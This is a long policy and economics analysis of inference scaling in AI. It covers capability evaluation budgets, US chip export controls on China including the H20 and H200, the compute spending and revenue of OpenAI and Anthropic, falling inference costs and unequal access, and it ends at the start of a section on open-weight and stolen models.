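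Better statistical methods can help when testing budgets are limited. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) identifies flaws in the usual ways of fitting these curves and proposes giving more attempts to harder problems. Singh and Singh accept that such forecasts can be useful, but want testers to publish them alongside the full range of outcomes that fit the data. That seems right for safety decisions, because a single projected score would not show how much it depends on the chosen formula.

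### What developers report now

Developers have adopted parts of this approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of company practices, lists cyber tests that gave a model 12 tries at each challenge. But OpenAI said in its 2025 system card for GPT-5, the document describing its safety tests, that it had not repeated those tests for a version that used more parallel compute. It considered the results for the ordinary version a good enough guide.

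OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) goes further in one area. It reports how well the model resists being talked into giving harmful help as the attacker makes more attempts, which is the kind of curve Brown wants. For dangerous capabilities, OpenAI correctly warns that its results are a lower bound and that longer runs could reveal more, but a regulator can't tell from this warning how much more.

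This matters most when a model falls just short of a threshold. On one biology test, predicting how well variants of a gene-therapy virus will package, Astra scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.6. A regulator would want to know whether that score was still rising when the test ended. Astra's predecessor scored 0.529, so newer models aren't obviously closing the gap, but that comparison doesn't show whether more compute would have raised Astra's score.

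OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability doesn't specify an inference budget. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets. Read literally, the definition covers a model that can do this however much the inference costs. But OpenAI has to choose a budget for its tests, and a model that falls short of the threshold at one budget might reach it at another. OpenAI did not have to resolve this ambiguity for Astra, which met the definition.

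Anthropic also publishes some information about compute. *Section 6*, an online summary of part of its system card for Mythos Preview, describes token limits for several tests and a graph of performance against compute for a web-search benchmark. That benchmark measures general usefulness, so the graph provides little evidence about dangerous abilities.

Anthropic's safety framework could take such curves into account. According to *Section 2*, a summary of another part of the same system card, the version adopted in February 2026 relies less on fixed thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. Such an assessment can consider a score that is still rising, without anyone first having to choose a token budget at which the model passes or fails. It also leaves more to the company's judgement, so outsiders would need to see the curve to check whether Anthropic had taken it seriously.

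## Nvidia's H20 and later chip exports to China

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The rules limited how fast an exported chip could do arithmetic, which largely determines how useful it is for training, but didn't limit its memory. The H20 was therefore poor at training models but very good at running them. For some tasks it generated text faster than the H100, which US rules kept out of China. Once developers began to get more of their progress from inference, the US government had to decide whether to block chips like the H20 too. It changed its policy several times in 2025 and 2026.

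### Why a chip weakened for training can run models well

During training, a chip can process many tokens at once because the whole text already exists, so it spends much of its time on arithmetic. A large run also needs thousands of chips, which constantly exchange updates to the model's weights. Training speed therefore depends mainly on how fast the chips do arithmetic and how fast data moves between them.

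A model generates text one token at a time. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights and a stored record of the text so far, called the key-value cache, from memory. This reading often takes longer than the arithmetic. In *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala estimates that chips use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating text, compared with 30% to 50% in training. The memory's most important properties are its capacity and its bandwidth, which is how fast the chip can read from it.

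The table compares the two chips, using Somala's figures for memory and Nvidia's specifications for the rest:

| | H20 | H100 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (trillion 8-bit operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 15% |
| Links to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.4 | 118% |

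Training often uses 16-bit arithmetic, which both chips do at half the 8-bit speed in the table. If the chips ran at half their peak 16-bit speed, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 23 days on 10,000 H100s and about five months on 10,000 H20s.

The H20 can, however, run a model slightly faster than the H100 when serving few users. A model with 40 billion one-byte weights takes up 40 gigabytes. At peak speed, the H20 reads these weights in 10 milliseconds and the H100 in about 12. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.27 milliseconds on the H20 and 0.04 on the H100, so the H20's slower arithmetic hardly matters. With one user, the H20 could write about 100 tokens per second and the H100 about 85. Somala reports a similar advantage of 20% when a chip serves few users at once. The H20 also has 56 gigabytes left for users' caches, compared with 40 on the H100.

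The H100 does better when serving many users at once. A chip can read the weights once for a whole batch of users, so the arithmetic grows with the batch while the time spent reading the weights stays the same. In this example, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 users on the H20 and about 290 on the H100. But the chip has to read each user's cache separately, and the cache grows with the length of the text. Long chains of reasoning and long agent tasks therefore make memory the main limit again, which suits the H20.

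How much China gained from the H20 depends on whether one measures arithmetic performance or memory bandwidth. Somala cites an estimate that Nvidia produced over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. A million H20s equal 150,000 H100s in arithmetic performance and nearly 1.2 million in memory bandwidth.

### From the H800 to the H200

The United States first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. The limits covered arithmetic speed and the links between chips, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower links but kept the H100's arithmetic speed. A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limits to cover the H800 in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded with the H20, which had full-speed links but much slower arithmetic.

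In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that this probably affected running models more than training them, although he did not think officials had given that as a reason. The rule applied to memory sold separately, which Chinese firms such as Huawei needed for their own chips, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 with its memory attached.

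The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia's results that August still showed no H20 sales in China for the quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

Later in 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20. It matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory, with a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. The chips would pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

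The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January. Officials had previously refused such exports by default, but would now consider each application individually if the chip was below limits on arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. The bandwidth limit shows that regulators no longer looked only at training performance, although they set it high enough, at 6.5 terabytes per second, to include the H200. Exports of a chip to China could not exceed half the number the seller had shipped to US customers. Buyers also had to control who used the chips remotely, for inference as well as training.

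A US official told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China was also deciding case by case which chips to let in. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's US licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

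Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia ended the trade within months, after selling China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's chip family in its third quarter. The company announced this on 17 November, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Huang had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States.

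### Renting chips outside China

A Chinese company could use a chip without importing it by renting one in a data centre abroad and accessing it over the internet. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces the legal basis to a 2009 opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that providing computing power remotely was not an export. The bureau confirmed this in 2014. But a Chinese company needed a licence to buy advanced chips for its own data centre abroad, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters in May.

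TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* gives the example of Megaspeed, which built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. Renting suited both training and inference, but a training run eventually ends, while a company serving millions of people needs the chips all year.

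A new US rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. This requirement applies worldwide. The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US companies. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

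The rule treats training and inference the same. It defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's arithmetic speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time, but enough to run one for many users.

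This measure ignores memory, a weakness it shares with the rules that produced the H20. About 5,000 chips with the H20's arithmetic speed would reach the same total as 760 H100s but have nearly eight times the memory bandwidth.

A customer could also try to stay below the limit by renting a little capacity at each of many sites. The rule counts data centres together if they share resources and balance work between them, which would cover most large inference services. It seems less likely to cover unconnected sites with different owners. Chips scattered this way would be hard to use for a training run, but they could still be used for inference because each site could run its own copy of the model.

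The rule also caused a dispute within the government. The bureau's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may still change.

### The argument that controls now matter more

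Heim told ChinaTalk that reasoning models make access to chips more important because they occupy chips for longer. A country short of chips has to serve fewer users or give each one less reasoning.

The effect on agents could be large. Suppose one country can run 10,000 agents at once, each with a budget of 50 million tokens, and another has one twenty-fifth of the chips. The second country can run 400 agents with the same budget, or 10,000 with 2 million tokens each. In AISI's example from computer security, a model's success rate fell from 30% to 5% with the smaller budget.

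A country's chip supply also limits how much training data it can generate and how many AI agents can help with its research. Heim said a company with ten times its competitor's compute in effect has ten times as many AI employees. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and earns less from customers, which leaves it less money to buy more chips.

This argument is consistent with China building good models. Heim said at the end of 2024 that a leading system took around 20,000 chips to train, which a determined company could still get. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, and argued that the number of chips each country owned mattered more. On this view, a model such as DeepSeek-R1 is poor evidence that the controls failed, and a better test is how many people and agents China can serve with it.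 Heim acknowledged that the controls would stop working if AI capabilities no longer depended mainly on compute.

### The argument that they matter less

The opposing argument relies on older chips keeping more of their value for inference than for training, because memory is often the limit on inference. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old might deliver 60% to 70% of a current chip's inference performance. China bought large numbers of Nvidia's A100, A800 and H800 chips before the rules tightened, and can keep using them for inference long after they are uncompetitive for training.

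Chinese chips can also run inference. Somala writes that DeepSeek got Huawei's Ascend 910C to reach 60% of the H100's inference performance. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Training on these chips is harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training.

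Inference can also run on chips spread across different locations. Many of China's supposed 10,000-chip clusters were separate groups of chips in different places, left partly idle after companies gave up on building their own models. Somala argues that these scattered chips are badly suited to a large training run but can run copies of a finished model.

Better software can stretch a limited supply of chips. DeepSeek's compression method shrank the key-value cache by more than 90%. Somala's scenario, in which China has one fifteenth of America's hardware but runs twice as much inference by using it 30 times as efficiently, is much too optimistic. He bases the 30-fold advantage on R1's cost being about 27 times lower than o1's, but 27 is also the ratio of OpenAI's price to DeepSeek's when R1 came out, and OpenAI's price included any profit it made. DeepSeek also published its methods, so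 American companies could use them too.

Some people go further and think the controls defeat their own purpose. Huang argued that selling American chips abroad would help US companies hold off Chinese rivals. Experts interviewed for AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said the curbs give Beijing another reason to speed up work on its own chips. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US restrictions.

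Somala, however, wanted the United States to ban the H20 before China could accumulate more of these chips, because inference chips stay useful for so long. His evidence shows that the early controls restricted chips based on the wrong property, but it doesn't show that China can do without large numbers of chips or establish how many it has.

### How much China could run in 2026

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its power capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site had the arithmetic speed of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee,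 has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

That comparison mainly concerns training, since the size of the largest site limits the size of a training run. For inference, a country can add its sites together. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equal to some 690,000 H100s by Cottier and Bye's conversion. Even combined, they would have less arithmetic capacity than Colossus 2 alone. China also has Nvidia chips and chips from other Chinese makers.

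Huawei is further behind Nvidia in current production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. It estimates that Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s, which would put Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, so they could understate how useful Huawei's chips are for inference. In a rough comparison of memory bandwidth based on Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's chips for the year would total about 3.9 million terabytes per second. Nvidia's would total at least 47 million, assuming all of them were only as fast as its B300, though many are newer. This measure is the most favourable to Huawei and raises its share to about 8%. The hardware argument is therefore right that inference narrows the gap, but Nvidia's total bandwidth is still at least 12 times Huawei's.

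Memory is also the part that China finds hardest to make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch thinks the company's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei has adapted by making two versions of its Ascend 950. One has slower memory and is meant for reading a user's request, when the chip can process many tokens at once. The other has HBM and is better suited to writing the answer. This is a sensible way to use scarce memory, particularly for agents, which read far more than they write. But controls on HBM still restrict the chips best suited to generating long chains of reasoning.

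DeepSeek, which had already got good inference performance from the older Ascend 910C, may use the new chips in large numbers. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, mentions a reported DeepSeek plan to install 160,000 of the HBM version at a new data centre. That would be half of Huawei's 2026 output of that version, as forecast by Epoch AI. If the report is right, DeepSeek considers Huawei's chips good enough for its own work, but one customer could use much of the supply.

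Chinese companies describe a shortage of AI chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because it could not meet demand at home. After the November rule, Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, according to Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) in *Jensen Huang is back*. At the end of 2024, by contrast, the historian Chris Miller told ChinaTalk that renting AI chips was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, which suggested that China either had enough chips or had little demand for them.

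The shortage has not stopped growth. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53% in a year. Buildings and electricity don't seem to be the main constraint. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data centre capacity of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. That is over 40% of the US figure, while China's share of new AI chips is far smaller.

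Export decisions can therefore significantly affect how much AI China can run. If an H200 costs about $25,000, the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned in one quarter would pay for 96,000 of them, which have more arithmetic capacity than the whole Horinger site. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would have more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

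On this evidence, inference scaling has made chip controls more important for anything that requires many users or agents, and has made controls based only on arithmetic speed easier to get around. But even strict controls would do little to stop a government agency or a company from running a capable model on a few important tasks, because that takes very few chips.

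## OpenAI and Anthropic: costs, prices and scarce computing capacity

American AI developers are short of computing capacity too, although they can buy far more of it than their Chinese rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed hundreds of billions of dollars to it. Whether smaller companies can compete with them depends partly on how the two split this money between running customers' tasks and developing models.

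### Fixed costs and costs per task

Because a developer pays to develop a model only once but pays for inference on every task, its average cost is

cost per task = development cost ÷ number of tasks + inference cost per task

Ord compares the traditional business of selling language models to selling software, which costs a lot to develop but little to supply to one more customer. The company with the most customers has the lowest average cost, so companies set low prices to attract customers, and the industry ends up with only a few firms. Ord argues that this would change if the next hundredfold increase in compute went into inference at deployment instead of pre-training, and that smaller firms might then be able to compete.

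Suppose there are two ways to build equally good models, one with more training and one with more inference. A large firm will sell 10 billion tasks over the model's life, and a small firm will sell 1 billion:

| | Development cost | Inference cost per task | Large firm's cost per task | Small firm's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training | $10 billion | $0.10 | $1.10 | $10.10 |
| More inference | $1 billion | $1.00 | $1.10 | $2.00 |

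The large firm pays the same in both cases. The small firm has no realistic chance in the first, but in the second it pays a little less than twice as much as its rival and might survive if it offers something specialised.

Large firms are also more efficient at inference, because a chip can serve many users at once, but this advantage runs out at a fairly small scale. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from China. The rack reaches its maximum output with about 870 simultaneous users if their requests are short and about 130 if they are longer, and a company much smaller than OpenAI could keep it that busy.

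### Why the biggest earners might get most of the chips

In the podcast interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel (2026), the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects the industry to become more concentrated because OpenAI and Anthropic earn more from each unit of compute than anyone else and can therefore pay more for it. He puts the basic cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of data centre power, and says that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. If a shortage pushed the cost up to $20 million, a competitor earning $18 million per megawatt would lose money on every chip it rented. Anthropic would still have $30 million per megawatt left, some of which it could use to rent more compute.

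His cost figure fits what is known about OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. That is about $13 million per megawatt for the year.

The figure of $50 million per megawatt probably doesn't cover all of Anthropic's chips, and it makes more sense if it covers only those that serve customers. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by the end of July. At $50 million per megawatt, Anthropic would have needed only 1.3 gigawatts to earn that much. But OpenAI estimated that Anthropic already had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Anthropic has been adding capacity quickly since.

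Inference scaling strengthens Patel's argument. The small firm in the example avoids a $10 billion development bill, but it needs ten times as much inference capacity for each task and must compete with Anthropic and OpenAI to rent it. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thought these two companies were the most likely cause. Anthropic had also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on compute in 2025. xAI develops its own models, so it could have used these chips to compete with Anthropic.

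Even so, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. Patel says that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the world total each year. They would then pass 50% in 2029, a little later than the title of Patel's interview suggests, and have about 80% within five years. As their share rises, their growth has to slow towards that of the whole industry, unless chip production speeds up.

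### What the 2026 accounts show

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, but its net loss was $23.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing costs. That is hard to reconcile with *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, in which Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, about $7 billion less than its revenue.

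Most of the loss must therefore come from something else, perhaps non-cash accounting charges. The same seems true of 2025, when Anthropic lost $12.1 billion in one quarter, although its compute bill for the whole year was only about $7 billion. The net loss is a poor guide to whether selling inference is profitable.

If less than a third of Anthropic's compute still went to customers rather than research, as Downing estimated for the first half of the year, serving them cost at most $3.3 billion in the third quarter, less than 20% of revenue. On that assumption, Anthropic's finances still look much like those of a software company, with high development costs and a large margin on each sale. Ord's argument depends on inference at deployment becoming the main cost, which has not happened at Anthropic.

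OpenAI is closer to Ord's scenario, since it used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users. It also seems to earn less revenue per dollar of compute than Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, but in August its revenue was running at a little over $40 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 1.7 times its compute spending. This comparison uses planned spending for OpenAI and actual results for Anthropic, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Anthropic could outbid even OpenAI for some chips.

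Both companies may be moving further from Ord's scenario. Patel and his interviewer discussed laboratories shifting compute from serving customers to research, as they expect AI to do more of the work of improving AI. Some of that research compute is used for inference. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured what the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers would have cost at customer prices. This inference doesn't grow with the number of customers, so it counts as a development cost in the cost formula. According to *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute was already going to uses other than inference and training runs in 2024.

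Outsiders have had to estimate these shares from press reports and financial filings. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has now released a snapshot of how it divides its compute. The snapshot is one of three measurements meant to help the public follow what happens inside AI laboratories.

### Inference as a long-term commitment

Scarce capacity also makes the distinction between fixed costs and costs per task less clear, because a company that wants chips in 2029 has to commit to them years earlier. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure. About $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, an average of around $107 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, put OpenAI's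 compute commitments at $750 billion.

Anthropic owes the money under such contracts whether or not customers use its models. In its filing, it warns that customers mostly pay for what they use, often without a long-term contract. Inference then acts as a fixed cost for the company, and a new competitor is limited by the size of the contract it can sign. Funding seems unlikely to constrain the largest firms soon. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute.

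These commitments could also help smaller firms. If demand grew more slowly than Anthropic and OpenAI expect, they would have idle chips and a strong incentive to rent them out cheaply.

So far, the 2026 figures support Patel more than Ord. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Smaller firms can still find customers, particularly for cheap open-weight models, but high inference costs have not yet taken much business away from the leaders.

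### Supply, demand and the shortage

Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Capacity measured in arithmetic alone grew 2.6 times. The larger figure uses an index, introduced by Li (2026) in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that also accounts for a chip's memory and its links to other chips. As with the H20, these can matter more than arithmetic when a model writes a long answer. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

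Demand has probably grown faster than supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the number of tokens people wanted at current prices was growing about tenfold a year. If supply grows 4.6-fold a year and demand tenfold, the ratio of demand to supply doubles about every 11 months.

How close the world is to running out depends heavily on what people use models for. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, could write if they all ran Kimi K2.6:

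| Text read before writing 1,000 tokens | Output of all Blackwell chips (tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million |

An agent working on a large codebase may read 128,000 tokens before writing anything, and at that length the same chips produce a fortieth as much. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The chips could easily supply this for short requests, but doing so for the longest ones would be difficult.

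That demand estimate is generous. Apple reportedly lets some engineers use $300 of tokens a day, and few employers would pay as much. Epoch AI also doesn't know how large the models behind current demand are. Companies' actions, such as paying more for chips and limiting customers' usage, are better evidence of a shortage.

### One per cent as many tasks

When a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, it can complete only 1% as many tasks with the same computing capacity. Ord notes that one can also think of the system as working 100 times more slowly, so that a one-hour job takes about four days.

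Epoch AI estimates that chips shipping between 2025 and 2027 could run about 30 million to 170 million agents at once using today's frontier models. Since agents don't sleep, they could work as many hours as 140 million to 720 million full-time employees. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, point out that this could exceed the number of workers in the United States. If a better model needed 100 times the inference, the same chips could do the work of only 1.4 million to 7.2 million people. That would still matter greatly in a single industry, such as software, but it would not replace a country's workforce.

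If capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, it will make up the loss in about three years, when it will be 97 times as large, up from 21 times after two years. At the 3.4-fold rate that Epoch AI estimated in May, making up the loss would take about three years and nine months.

The wait could be shorter, because developers also find ways to do the same task with less inference. If they cut the amount needed to a third each year while capacity grew 4.6-fold, the number of tasks they could run would rise almost 14-fold a year and make up the loss in about 21 months. But a company won't necessarily use all its new chips for one model, and may need many of them to develop the next.

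### How fast the price of a given performance falls

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability soon falls, in response to Ord's concern that inference scaling imposes a lasting cost on users. To answer about 27% of problems on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million that December. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

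Estimates of the general trend vary widely:

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | Cost of reaching a given ability | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman and Emberson | Cost of a fixed level of performance over three years | About 13-fold |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running a set of benchmarks | 27- or 73-fold |
| Scher | Price per million tokens | About 82-fold |
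| Earlier Epoch AI estimate | Price trends on several benchmarks | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |

Some of the variation comes from measuring different things. The price per token can fall while a model uses more tokens on each task, so the cost of completing the task is a better measure. The results also depend on the method of averaging. Ruiloba Portilla got a median of 73-fold across several performance levels, but a weighted average of about 32,000-fold, because o1 had been exceptionally expensive at one level. Without that level, the weighted average was 27-fold.

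The range from 5- to 13-fold seems safest for planning. Epoch AI says its earlier price estimate is not ideal because it leaves out reasoning models. Even the lower figures may overstate progress, since developers often make models cheaper by distillation, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real work. Models below a certain size may also be unable to work well as agents, however developers train them.

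Better chips explain only a small part of the fall, because chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rest comes from shorter reasoning, more efficient software and smaller models that match older large ones.

Customers may not spend less even as prices fall. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the situation as a Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. A company that always wants the best available model keeps paying the high initial price, because it moves to a new model before the old one becomes cheap. The burden Ord describes is therefore lasting for that company, but temporary for one that is content with last year's level of ability.

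### The first systems to match human workers

Ord expects that a system that reached human-level ability mainly through pre-training might cost much less to run than a person's wages. Its owner could deploy it at a profit immediately and spend the profit on chips to run more copies. This cycle could transform an economy quickly. Inference scaling delays the start of the cycle, because a system that costs more to run than the worker it replaces makes no profit.

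In the example Ord gave 80,000 Hours, such a system might cost $10,000 an hour. The cost would reach $50 an hour in about two years if it fell 13-fold a year, or in about three years and four months if it fell five-fold a year. Governments would have that long to study a system they knew would become cheap. That is much better than no warning, but not long enough to retrain a workforce or to pass and test several new laws.

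The delay would be shorter for some uses than for others. Ord suggests comparing the cost of a system with wages one job at a time, since AI is already much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others. Some work is worth more than $10,000 an hour, possibly including research that improves a laboratory's next model. The laboratory also pays only the cost of inference, without a seller's margin. The companies that build expensive human-level systems could therefore be the first to use them, which would speed up AI progress before the public noticed much change.

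There may also be no expensive period, because developers are still improving models through training too. The calculation gives reason to expect some delay between a system's first demonstration and its wide use, but it is a poor basis for predicting how long that delay will last.

### Who can pay for more thinking

Before reasoning models, rich people could not easily buy much better AI answers than anyone else. Anton Leicht, in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, written soon after OpenAI announced o3, notes that $20 a month had bought the best AI assistance available for most purposes. OpenAI then introduced a $200 subscription with access to a version of o1 that used more inference. Ord concludes that users no longer all receive similar AI services.

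The gap is much larger at work. An engineer who used $300 of tokens a day for 20 working days a month would use $6,000 of tokens, which is 30 times the price of the $200 subscription and 300 times the price of the $20 one.

Subscribers can also get less than they expected for the same price. Many pay a flat rate, so a customer who runs agents all day can cost the company far more than one who asks a few questions. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that Anthropic made subscribers' limits run out faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools, including the agent software OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. Several weeks earlier, the head of its coding product had said that the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Such a change can make the same model less able to finish hard tasks, and customers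 might not notice it.

OpenAI also had to make choices, and began closing its video generator, Sora, as its coding assistant reached four million developers a week. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* quotes a leaked memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer blamed Anthropic's restrictions on a "strategic misstep" in buying too little compute. But in April, Axios reported that Anthropic's more careful spending had made its shares more attractive to investors than OpenAI's. Anthropic seems to have adopted OpenAI's view since then, as its compute spending is now growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

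If the shortage continues, Epoch AI expects the price of large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller ones. Those users need not end up with worse models than they use now, because small models are improving so quickly. The inequality can be measured by how long people have to wait. If prices fall 13-fold a year, someone who can pay only a tenth as much gets the same performance about 11 months later. If they fall five-fold, the wait is about 17 months. The best open models that run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less.

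A one-year delay hardly matters to someone who wants help with a tax form, but it matters much more when people compete, as opposing lawyers do, or when a small business has to defend its computers against attackers who can afford more tokens.

Leicht thinks the gap's appearance will matter more in politics than its actual size. It is easy to tell a story in which a wealthy technology elite keeps the best AI for itself and plans to use it to eliminate ordinary people's jobs. He expects groups that stand to lose from automation to use this story, much as dockworkers' unions have resisted automated ports. People worried about AI safety may be tempted to join them, but he thinks this would be a mistake because it would tie safety to a divisive argument about inequality.

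He also expects more support for governments to provide AI themselves, especially in Europe, but doubts that they would do it well. Few governments could match the companies' 2026 commitments, which is another reason for doubt. A government could instead subsidise people's use of existing models. But while chips are scarce, subsidies would partly raise prices for everyone who doesn't receive them, and much of the money would go to the companies that already have the most compute.

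## Open-weight and stolen models: what they are worth when running them is costly

A company that can't afford to develop a leading model may be able to download an open-weight one, and a criminal group or a government might steal a closed one, but they would still have to pay to run it. Ord argues that inference scaling makes free and stolen weights somewhat less valuable. In his scenario, training compute stops growing at about the level of GPT-5, while inference at deployment grows a hundredfold. A thief would then avoid the cost of development but still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total.

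### How much free weights save

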